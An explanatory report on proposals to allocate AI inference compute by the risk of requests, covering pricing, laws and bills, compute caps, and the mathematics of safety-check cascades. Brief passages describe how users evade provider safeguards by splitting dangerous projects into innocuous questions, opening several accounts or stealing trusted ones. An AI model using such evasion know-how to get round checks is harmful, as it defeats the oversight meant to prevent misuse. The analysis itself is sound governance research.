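# Risk-based allocation of inference compute to AI requests: what has been proposed and what is known

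## Inference compute, risk scores and three ways of linking them

Inference compute is the computation an AI model uses to answer requests, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A developer trains a given version of a model once, but inference happens every time a person asks a chatbot a question or a program calls the model. The amount of inference compute can vary enormously between requests. For example, a hard mathematics problem might get 1,000 times the compute of an easy one (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). Training doesn't allow this choice, because a larger model takes more compute to run on every request, including easy ones.

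Companies already vary the compute they use for different requests to save money and to sell better answers at higher prices. Risk-based allocation would vary it for safety, according to the harm that answering a request might cause. Few people have proposed this directly, and such a brief description covers policies that contradict one another. The evidence comes from laws and policy papers, some mathematics, experiments on how extra compute changes a model's behaviour, tests of automated risk ratings, feasibility studies of outside monitoring, and companies' accounts of their own systems.

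### How a provider serves a request

A request is one call to a model by a user or a program. The model provider, the company that serves the model, first splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The input usually includes standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any attached documents as well as the user's latest message. The model processes all of this and then generates its output one token at a time, which is why providers charge most for output, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* If the next request opens with the same text, the provider can reuse its stored work, and it bills this "cached" input at a steep discount.

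A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter (adjustable number) it uses. Epoch AI, a research group, used this rule to estimate that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, needs 10^14 operations for an answer of 500 tokens, or about a page, assuming it uses 100 billion parameters. A hundred billion such answers would take 10^25 operations, the level of training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

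The size of the model therefore determines the cost of each token, and a provider can change that cost by sending a request to a different model. List prices give a rough idea of the range. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output tokens at $0.50 per million for the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and $40 per million for the large Claude Fable 5.2.

The number of tokens varies too. Most leading models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers can choose how much through a reasoning-effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips this reasoning on simple tasks at the lowest level and has no limit on its depth at the highest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max. OpenAI says that higher effort doesn't change the price per token but can change how many tokens the model uses. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured the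 effect over 2,700 runs of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on five programming tasks. The average cost of a run rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at the maximum. Kimi solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time across all settings, so spending more could barely improve its success rate on those four.

Another way to use more inference compute is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best or most common answer. Ten attempts produce about ten times as much output as one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) counts repeated sampling and longer reasoning among the ways capability now grows after training.

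An agent is a model that works in a loop. It uses tools to search the web or run code, reads the result, and decides on the next step. One instruction can lead to hundreds of requests, each including the whole history so far. Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 on real software problems and found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem.

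Finally, the provider may run safety checks, which do not improve the answer itself. A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that detects requests or answers in dangerous categories. In a cascade, the provider runs a check that uses little compute on everything, then runs one that uses more compute only on what the first check flags. The compute used for a request therefore includes at least two quantities, one for answering and one for checking, and a provider can raise either while lowering the other.

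### A short answer and a long task in dollars

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of fresh input, $10 for input that the provider also stores in the cache, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. The first example is a 500-token question with a 500-token answer. The second is an agent task of 200 requests that starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns another 500, so the history grows by 1,000 tokens and the model processes all of it again.

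| | Short answer | Agent task of 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 500 tokens, $0.004 | 200,000 tokens, $2.00 |
| Cached input | none | 19.9 million tokens, $3.98 |
| Output | 500 tokens, $0.020 | 100,000 tokens, $4.00 |
| Total | $0.024 | $9.98 |

The task costs about 400 times as much as the answer, with 200 times the output and about 20,000 times as many tokens in total. Anyone who wants to give risky requests "ten times the compute" therefore has to specify the unit. Prices also depend on the provider's discounts. Without caching, the same task would cost about $165. With caching, it would cost about $14 on GPT-6.2 Astra at the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, because OpenAI charges twice as much for cached input. The short answer would cost the same.

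Real tasks vary far more than this. At the top end, Anthropic had dozens of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, the output alone would cost $240,000, ten million times as much as the short answer.

Providers also can't easily tell in advance how much compute a task will use. Bai and colleagues found that token use varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, and that models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. Measuring a trial run works better than asking the model for a prediction. With one trial run costing 11 cents, Smékal cut the typical error in predicting a new task's cost from 161% to 36%, though on only five tasks and one model.

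Dollars are an imperfect measure of computation because part of the price is for speed. Anthropic halves its rates for customers who can wait for a batch of answers and doubles them for a fast mode on Fable 5.2. Cutting tokens can even raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to recover what was missing.

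Checking a response can cost much less than generating it. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for jobs such as classification, and at its input price, reading the short question and answer once costs a hundredth of a cent, less than half a percent of what the answer cost. Reading the finished agent transcript once costs about ten cents. But if the checker reread the full history at each of the 200 steps without caching, it would cost about $8, nearly as much as the task. Providers' own classifiers may cost more or less than Haiku, but rereading at every step would still cost far more than a single reading.

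### Risk, difficulty and value

A risk score estimates how likely a request is to lead to harm, sometimes weighted by how bad the harm would be. In the weighted form it is an expected loss:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Weighting probability by the size of the loss can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, one request has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $1,000 fraud, and another has a one-in-ten-million chance of contributing to an epidemic that does $100 billion of damage. The fraud is a million times more likely, but the epidemic has the larger expected loss, at $10,000 against $100. Nobody can check a probability of one in ten million by counting cases, so expected loss, the score that matters most for catastrophic risks, is also the one that depends most on judgement.

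A classifier's output usually differs from such a score in two further ways. First, a classifier may report a 95% probability that a text is about dangerous biology, which is not the probability that anyone will be harmed. Second, the relevant harm when deciding whether to answer is the harm that answering adds. Even for an alarming topic, this may be close to zero if the user could find the same information in a textbook.

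Difficulty, meaning how much work a good answer takes, is separate from risk. A model could copy a dangerous recipe from a document with almost no effort, while the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took billions of tokens and is harmless. Difficulty is also only a rough guide to compute. Bai and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need for each of 500 problems with the number of tokens agents used, and found a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

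Value is what the answer is worth to the user or to everyone else, and spending does not measure that either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* argues that token counts are unlikely to be a reliable measure of value to an organisation because they track cost so poorly on single tasks. A request can also be both valuable and risky, which a single score for "importance" would hide. For example, a question about how a disease spreads may matter equally to a hospital and to someone planning an attack.

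### Three rules and one laboratory question

A provider can link compute to risk in three ways. *Extra checking* means using more compute to examine risky requests before answering them. *Withholding* means giving risky requests less compute or a less capable model, or refusing them. *Priority* means giving more compute to requests the provider considers valuable or to users it trusts.

Suppose an account opened yesterday asks which steps in handling a bacterial culture release droplets that people can inhale, and how to prevent this. A new laboratory technician needs to know this. Someone who wants to infect people might also find the first half of the answer useful, and the provider knows too little about the user to tell which of the two is asking.

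With extra checking, the provider sends the question to a classifier that uses more compute, and perhaps to a human reviewer. It might also let the model reason for longer about which details to include. The provider spends more on the request, and if the question passes, the technician gets the best answer the provider can give.

Withholding reduces the compute used for the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a system of this kind, in which less capable models answer many of the biology and cybersecurity queries that the company's safeguards flag. If the classifier flags the technician's question even though it is harmless (a false positive), the technician gets a weaker answer about laboratory safety.

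Under a priority scheme, the compute this request receives depends on whether the provider ranks by value or by trust. A provider that ranks requests by value would use its strong model and plenty of reasoning, because preventing a laboratory infection is valuable. One that ranks users by trust would put a day-old account at the back of the queue, but would give the same request generous compute if it came from a verified biosafety officer.

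A provider can combine the rules, for example by checking a question more thoroughly and then having a weaker model answer it. Anthropic pairs withholding with a form of priority by letting security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work triggers the safeguards apply for verification and have the safeguards adjusted. So some of the conflict between the rules disappears once it is clear whether a proposal is about compute for checking or compute for answering.

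When the same model reasons about whether to help and about how to help, the provider cannot increase one kind of reasoning without increasing the other. Extra tokens might help the model notice that a request is suspicious, but they might also make its answer more useful to an attacker. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the case for either extra checking or withholding compute depends a good deal on it.

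### Requests, accounts and data centres

Who can apply a rule depends on the level at which compute is allocated. For a single request, the provider can usually read the text and choose the model, reasoning effort and checks to suit it, but it lacks context. A person can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and the worrying step in an agent task of 200 requests may look like any other.

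At the account level, a provider can assess requests together, and it learns more from thirty questions in a week about culturing, drying and dispersing bacteria than from any one of them. The usual control is a rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens an account may use in a given period. Anthropic's standard limits rise through three tiers. Verification also works at the account level, because the provider verifies a customer rather than a single request. People can evade these controls by opening several accounts or stealing one that the provider already trusts.

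In a data centre, the relevant party is often a compute provider, which rents out chips and usually cannot see what its customers do with them. Ansari points out that customer identity checks developed around large, identifiable clients who commit to long training jobs, whereas inference consists of many small requests, many of them generated by programs. Ord adds that operators can spread inference over many sites more easily than training, which makes it harder for a government to oversee by monitoring the largest sites. A state could still cap a data centre's total compute, but the model provider would decide whose requests received less.

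## What laws and policy proposals say

None of the laws, bills and policy papers discussed here sets a compute budget for a single request according to its risk. The laws and most of the bills use training compute to decide which models or developers need extra scrutiny. Some of the policy papers propose limiting or tracking inference compute. But the proposals that deal with single requests set the same limit for dangerous and harmless ones, and the proposals that depend on who is using the compute, or what for, apply to customers, companies or countries.

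### European and state law

The EU AI Act requires developers whose models exceed 10^25 training operations to evaluate and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The European Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice, because regulators can't evaluate every model that might qualify. The threshold covers cumulative training compute, and Caputo thinks its wording would have to be read very broadly to include the compute that reasoning adds.

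In September 2026, Ansari found no obligations tied to inference in the EU AI Act's threshold, Britain's non-statutory code for frontier AI, or the US executive order that Donald Trump revoked on returning to office. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and Ord reports that this code does make them account for inference compute.

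These two findings are compatible, because the threshold determines which models need a risk assessment and the code covers how to do one. If a developer tests a model at low reasoning effort, finds that it can't help with a biological weapon, and then sells it with ten times as much reasoning, the test no longer describes the product. A duty to account for inference compute in the model's assessment addresses that problem, but it doesn't determine how much compute the developer should use for each request afterwards.

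California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier developer by how much computing power a company has used, or intends to use, to train a model (text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). Ord points out that the EU could switch to a threshold based on what models can do with ample inference compute, because the Act already allows designation by capability. California's law doesn't allow this.

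New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to those in California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft with largely the same main requirements. Under the draft, large developers would publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and review it every year. Developers would publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. None of these duties applies to inference compute, so a provider could meet them all while giving every request the same amount, or while giving dangerous requests the most.

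### Bills before Congress

Congress has yet to pass a law of this kind, but several bills are pending. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drew up in July, also uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Its rules on changes to a model could apply to inference. Developers would have to disclose a "substantial modification", which is a significant change to a model's deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are opening the model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights and adding a feature. Raising the maximum reasoning effort tenfold might also count, though the bill doesn't mention it. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the criteria. These could specify whether such an increase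 counts.

The same official could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so if extra inference made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to vote again to bring them under the Act. A Senate bill from September 2025 has the same threshold, and the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

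The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets out a test of whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. It excludes the risk from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. To score a request, a provider would likewise need an expected loss, a benefit to compare it with, and a way to count only the harm that answering adds. But the bill applies its test to a whole model, so one judgement covers billions of requests.

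Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
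| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

SAFE is the most likely of the three to cover inference compute. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Inference compute is arguably one of those inputs when AI agents use it to write code and run experiments for a laboratory. If so, the centre could cap how much of it a company uses to build its next model. Hashim and colleagues think the clause would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a cap would limit a company's total use of inference compute for one purpose, though. Most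 of the bill's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

Other proposals in Congress are less relevant to compute allocation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that includes a duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care is a general standard that normally leaves the method to the company, though a court might one day decide that reasonable care includes checking a suspicious request before allocating a lot of compute to it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence altogether, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

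### Why a threshold can't easily count inference

If training compute no longer measures what a model can do, legislators could try adding inference compute to the total. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the first version of his paper on the subject, explains why this is hard. He offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, which amounts to:

effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

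A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with almost 10^27 if it were given 10,000 times its usual inference compute. It would reach the EU's threshold at about 27 times the usual amount. The same model could therefore be unregulated when one customer asks for a recipe, but presumed by law to pose systemic risk when another asks for 30 attempts at a hard problem.

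The position of that line is also uncertain. In the later version, Ord says ten times as much inference can have the same effect as three to ten times as much training. On those figures, the model would reach the threshold at about 10 to 100 times its usual compute, and the gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases. The gains also differ between tasks, so a regulator would need experiments on each kind of task to know which requests to count.

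Ord writes that current thresholds aim to "regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A regulator can examine a model once, before its release. To regulate uses, someone has to track how much compute each request gets and perhaps its purpose, and usually only the provider can see both.

Ord considers keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He worries that this compromise would add complexity and blur a clear line. It would also cover many models now, because most leading models reason before they answer, and in practice it might work like a single lower threshold.

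His views on thresholds softened between the two versions. In the first, he predicted that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance by training compute. In the second, he recommends keeping the thresholds and adjusting them, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. He also adds an argument for looking at single tasks. Someone who steals a model to answer a few questions about chemical or biological weapons doesn't need to serve millions of users, so they can use an enormous amount of compute on each question, which would make more models good enough for the purpose. A rule based on total use would probably miss this person, whose total might be small.

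### A declared budget for each call

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that nobody had produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. Ansari's September paper lists twenty possible mechanisms, most built on technology that providers already use. They include rate limits for each caller and filters on each output, but none sets a compute budget by the risk of the request.

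*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026) comes closest to a rule about single requests. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. R1 still matched the performance that OpenAI had reported for its reasoning model, o1.

The first of Caparelli Piochi's three proposed reforms would require a provider to declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can choose for one call to the model. Signed technical specifications and detailed logs would allow outsiders to check the declaration. The second reform would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, because small models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger at standard settings.

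Only the third reform depends on risk. For high-risk applications, providers would keep complete logs of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request. The abstract of *The Inference Gap* refers to "regulated applications", so the trigger seems to be the customer's field, such as medicine, rather than the content of a request. Caparelli Piochi wants the EU to add all three reforms to its code of practice as technical annexes, and suggests that national AI safety institutes could adopt them by updating their test protocols.

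The proposal doesn't connect its budget for each call to its category of high-risk use. The budget is a single ceiling for the whole deployment, and the risk category determines who keeps logs. A legislator could require a lower ceiling for high-risk uses, which would be a form of withholding. Caparelli Piochi doesn't suggest this, and it would be a blunt rule, because a hospital is a high-risk setting whose requests may deserve the most careful reasoning.

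A ceiling on each call also leaves agents largely unconstrained. If the declared maximum were 50,000 tokens, an agent making 200 calls could still use ten million. Caparelli Piochi recognises that tests of single calls miss what agents do over many calls, but overstates the scale by saying that the combined inference compute of the calls in an agent task can far exceed the model's training compute. The 200-request task in the previous section would take about 6 × 10^16 operations on a model with 100 billion parameters. It would take nearly 60 million such tasks to match R1's training compute, though a popular model's total use can easily reach that level.

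Enforcement is also limited because developers of open-weight models can't control how much compute other people use to run them. Caparelli Piochi therefore asks them only for disclosure in the documentation. Logs also help enforcement only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and often it doesn't.

### A hard cap on every output

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposes a legal limit on inference compute to prevent superintelligence. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he would cap the compute for any model output at 10^27 operations in total, and the rate at which a system produces outputs at 10^20 operations per second.

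The first cap is mainly a limit on training, though it sounds like a budget for each request. Under the definition in the essay's *Appendixes*, the compute behind an output includes everything that went into training the model. If a model was trained with 10^25 operations, each of its answers counts as at least 10^25. Writing a page of text adds about 10^14, a hundred-billionth as much, whether the page is dangerous or harmless.

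Under this definition, an agent couldn't avoid the cap by splitting a task into many calls, as it could with a ceiling for each call. If a model works from text that another model wrote, the compute behind that text counts too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. But someone would have to track where every piece of text came from, which would be a huge job when agents routinely read one another's work.

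The second cap is on speed. By Aguirre's estimate, 10^18 operations per second takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the cap would correspond to about 100,000 of them working as one system. At that speed, a system would take nearly four months to use 10^27 operations. For systems that run at a steady rate, the appendixes approximate the system's speed by the total speed of the cluster, so this cap also limits machines rather than individual users' requests.

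Governments would enforce the caps, starting with the United States and later through an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Companies would report compute above 10^25 operations, or 10^18 operations per second, at first as quarterly estimates and eventually as a verified figure attached to each output. Chips could also have built-in meters. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would license a set amount of computation, and the user would need permission for more. The governor could switch a model off by refusing that permission.

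Aguirre doesn't propose allocating compute by risk, although a metering system could in principle support it, with small licences for some users and large ones for others. His privacy protections would make that difficult, because the governor could see how much computation a chip performs but not the data or the model, and so couldn't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. Aguirre sorts AI systems into risk tiers according to how autonomous, general and intelligent they are, with stricter safety requirements in the higher tiers. But the same two caps apply to all systems, and anything above either cap is banned until there is an international agreement to raise that cap.

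He acknowledges that the caps would become less effective over time. He cites a study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, a cap would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years to keep the same effect. Eventually, he says, compute might stop being a useful measure, and governments would need rules based more directly on risk or capability.

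### Reports of unusually large use

Under Caputo's proposal, cloud companies would track how much compute is used for inference and notify regulators when it passed a threshold set above the amount used to train the model. They wouldn't report use that was authorised or came from a trusted party. Regulators would investigate whether the reported use was dangerous.

The exemption for trusted parties resembles a priority scheme that ranks users by trust, except that trusted users would avoid an investigation rather than get more compute. The proposal also wouldn't automatically reduce anyone's compute. Caputo leaves open how a customer becomes trusted, so the exemption's effects would depend heavily on whether a university could get that status as easily as a large company.

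A threshold this high would also miss almost all tasks. Even if generating each token of Anthropic's Fermat proof used a trillion parameters, the whole output would have taken only about a thousandth of the compute needed to trigger a report for a model trained with 10^25 operations. The rule might catch a state or a company running a vast number of agents, but it wouldn't catch Ord's thief, who asks only a few compute-intensive questions. A lower threshold might, but many more legitimate customers would be reported too.

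Caputo acknowledges that the system would be more intrusive than one that only detects large training runs, because investigators would have to learn something about what customers were doing. He also acknowledges that it might fail if a model can become dangerous without extraordinary spending, since harmful use would then look the same as ordinary use. He would consider the idea only if risks rose sharply. A separate practical question is how well cloud companies could check their customers.

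### Allocation between projects and countries

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes allocating compute for safety and public benefit, but on a far larger scale than individual requests. It defines allocation as the ability to influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom", and describes four ways to use it: favouring beneficial AI development, redistributing AI development and deployment within or between countries, changing the overall pace of AI progress, and pooling resources in a joint project. For example, a government could give vaccine researchers access to public chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these policies would be desirable.

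The closest parallel is a priority scheme that ranks projects, rather than requests, by value. Some of the reasoning carries over, since in both cases someone has to decide which uses are beneficial, but most of the practical advantages do not. Sastry and colleagues favour compute as a policy tool because large clusters are easy to detect, officials can measure compute and exclude people from it, and only a few companies make the chips. A provider can measure the compute used to write one page of text, but nobody outside the data centre can detect a model writing it.

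The paper also recommends leaving small-scale AI compute out of regulation, partly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. A government that followed this advice would have little reason to set compute budgets for single requests. It is less clear how the advice applies to companies. The paper's definition of "policymaker" includes decision-makers at AI companies, but a provider already handles its customers' text, so a rule about single requests would intrude less on privacy if the provider made it. The concern about concentrated power would remain, because a few companies would decide who gets the best answers.

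### Does context matter more than compute?

Every proposal that treats heavy compute use as a warning sign is open to the objection that the harm a request does depends mainly on who is asking, what they can already do and how they will use the answer. The technician and the attacker in the previous section's example might send the same words and get the same number of tokens.

Training compute has a similar weakness. The law firm Cravath (2026) points out that developers can train a model on another model's outputs and get powerful capabilities with a fraction of the compute, so models below a threshold can pose similar risks to those above it. Sastry and colleagues list specialised models that need little compute as one of the limits of their approach. Aguirre describes compute as "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", and would put an expert virology system under stricter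 rules even if it were narrow and did not act on its own initiative.

Ansari and Ord would keep compute thresholds as a first filter. A regulator has to choose which models to examine before the public has used them, when there is little context. Training compute is known by then, and models that used a lot of it are still more likely to be among the most capable. The regulator can examine capabilities and uses afterwards. In Caputo's reporting scheme, too, a number triggers the investigation and people then judge the context.

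This is a good defence of a threshold, because a mistake usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary investigation or some paperwork. It is a weaker defence of a hard cap, which has no second stage. A cap would stop a harmless project that needed 10^28 operations but allow an attack that needed little compute. Aguirre could reply that his caps are for one danger, superintelligence, which he thinks can't arise without huge amounts of compute. He could also reply that rival countries will find a fixed number easier to verify than a judgement about context. The case for his caps depends on superintelligence needing that much compute, and it gets weaker as algorithms become more efficient.

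The objection applies less to risk-based allocation because the provider judges risk from context and then changes the compute in response, rather than using compute to measure danger. But this only helps if the provider can judge a request well enough from what it sees, and if changing the compute changes the chance of harm. Cutting the reasoning budget won't prevent a dangerous answer that needs very little reasoning, even if the risk score is accurate.

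Using more context also requires closer monitoring of customers. Aguirre's governor would measure only quantities of computation, and Caputo's investigators would learn roughly what a suspicious customer was doing, but a provider setting budgets by risk would examine the text of every request. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. If a legislature wanted risk-based budgets, the least intrusive version would probably require the model provider to set them, since it already processes the text, and have a regulator test the provider's method on sample requests instead of reading what customers wrote.

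## The allocation problem worked out mathematically

A provider that wants to check risky requests more thoroughly needs a rule for turning a risk score into an amount of compute. The mathematics of such rules is older than AI. The best rule depends mostly on how fast extra checking reduces the chance of missing something. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### How much checking each request should get

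Suppose a request has a probability p of leading to harm of size H if the provider answers it. A check that uses an amount of compute c misses the harm with probability m(c), which falls as c rises. If the check detects the harm, the provider refuses to answer and the harm doesn't happen. Compute costs λ per unit. The provider wants to minimise the sum, over all requests, of

pH × m(c) + λc

Here pH × m(c) is the expected harm that gets past the check, and λc is the cost of the check. One more unit of compute costs λ and reduces the expected harm by pH times the fall in m. The provider should therefore keep checking until

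pH × (fall in m per unit of compute) = λ

The simplest assumption is that each unit of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining misses. Then m(c) = e^(−kc), where a larger k means a faster check, and m falls by k × e^(−kc) per unit. Solving for c gives

c = (1/k) × ln(kpH/λ) if kpH is greater than λ, and c = 0 otherwise

An earlier example compared a request carrying $100 of expected loss from fraud with one carrying $10,000 from an epidemic. If each cent of checking cuts the remaining misses tenfold, the fraud request should get 4.4 cents of checking and the epidemic request 6.4 cents. The epidemic request carries a hundred times the risk but gets less than 50% more checking. Each tenfold rise in risk adds ln(10)/k, which is one cent here, whatever the starting risk. Requests with an expected loss below 0.43 cents get no check.

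The best plan leaves the same expected harm, λ/k, in every request that gets a check, which is 0.43 cents in the example. A riskier request needs more checking to get down to that level, but each tenfold reduction in expected harm takes the same amount of compute.

Naval searchers use the same formula. Koopman began developing the theory in the 1940s for finding a stationary target, such as a sunken ship (Hong 2022, *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*). The searchers start with the most likely places and widen the search as those become less promising. Hong proves that, with an exponential detection curve, every place searched so far is equally likely to contain the target.

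A provider may have a fixed amount of compute for checking rather than a price. λ then becomes a "shadow price", which the provider raises until total demand fits the budget. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, use this method to divide reasoning tokens among mathematics problems, and give no tokens to problems where the benefit would never cover the shadow price. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar method to split the shared-budget problem into a separate problem for each request, then trains a small classifier to imitate the solutions quickly. If the budget for safety checks is fixed, heavy traffic raises λ and the provider lets more risk through.

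Skipping extra computation in low-risk cases can be harmless if the risk estimates are good. In the simulated control tasks of *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026), a controller that searched for a better plan only when it predicted danger took exactly the same actions as one that always searched, with 18% to 70% less running time.

### The shape of the curve

The logarithm in the formula comes from the exponential assumption. In 1961, de Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* called that assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for others, and gave a method for any detection curve. Research on AI suggests at least two alternatives to the exponential curve.

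*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) presents a model that reproduces a common pattern in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by ten. If the accuracy of checks rises with compute in the same way, the best amount of compute to use on checking a request is proportional to the request's risk.

Averaging over requests can also make the miss rate fall more slowly than exponentially as checking increases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get models to comply with harmful prompts. The failure rate fell exponentially for each problem, but the average fell much more slowly because a few problems had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. A provider that can't tell which harmful requests are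 well disguised faces a similar average. If the chance that one pass of a checker detects the harm is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average miss rate after c passes is 1/(1 + c), and the best amount of checking grows with the square root of risk.

| How the miss rate falls | Best amount of checking | Effect of ten times the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, as e^(−kc) | (1/k) × ln(kpH/λ) | Adds a fixed amount |
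| As 1/(1 + c) | √(pH/λ) − 1 | Roughly 3.2 times as much checking |
| By b × ln(c) | b × pH/λ | Ten times as much checking |

Wan and colleagues found that a model's reasoning on mathematics problems achieved almost nothing until it reached a minimum length, then improved quickly and levelled off. If a checker also needs a minimum amount of work before it detects anything, a smaller check is useless and the provider has to choose between a full check and none. Providers therefore can't justify giving a request ten times the checking because it carries ten times the risk unless they have measured how detection changes with the amount of checking.

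### Compute should follow the harm it prevents

The speed of a check, k, also differs between requests. The laboratory technician and the attacker in the earlier example might send identical words, so reading them for longer would achieve little. When k is close to zero, kpH is below λ and the best amount of text checking is zero, however high the risk. The provider would do better to spend the money on verifying who the user is.

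A fast check also needs little compute because it finishes early, so in the exponential model the best amount of compute is highest at a moderate k, where it reaches pH/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports the same ceiling for the Gordon-Loeb model of company security budgets, though later work found exceptions. In that model, a company can benefit from spending more to protect a moderately vulnerable database than a highly vulnerable one.

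He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, derive a similar rule for making answers better rather than for catching misuse. With one cheap and one premium level of compute, the premium should go to the tasks with the highest

cost of failure × gain in the chance of success

On 300 software tasks, the hardest tasks tended to gain the least from an upgrade (a correlation of −0.78), because even the best systems failed many of them. A task's description also did not reliably predict its gain, so He and colleagues ranked tasks by predicted cost of failure alone. Upgrading the top quarter raised success on the most consequential tasks to 51%, compared with 19% when they upgraded a random quarter. Overall accuracy stayed at about 18%.

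Ranking tasks by consequence reduced the weighted loss from failures by 21.8% compared with giving the premium to the hardest tasks. Knowing the gain would have helped further. Ranking by consequence times measured gain reduced the loss by 30.7%, but this figure is six or seven points too high because the same results were used to choose the tasks and to score the choice. Ranking by consequence alone worked fairly well here partly because consequence and gain were almost unrelated. In misuse they could be negatively related, if the people planning the worst harm also take the most care to disguise it.

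Measuring the gain on each request isn't practical. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) points out that estimating it by trial can use more compute than the request would eventually get. Measuring it for a class of requests is easier. *Not All Visual Tokens Are Equally Safe to Remove* (2026) sorts questions about images into high and low consequence, in one version by keywords. It then tests several budgets for each class on a sample and picks the best pair. A safety team could do the same with requests it has already investigated.

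### Two screens in a row

In a cascade, a first screen that uses little compute estimates the risk of each request, and that estimate determines whether to run a second screen that uses more. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The first screen catches 95% of the harmful requests, wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones and uses 1% as much compute as an answer. The second catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% and uses 50% as much compute as an answer. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

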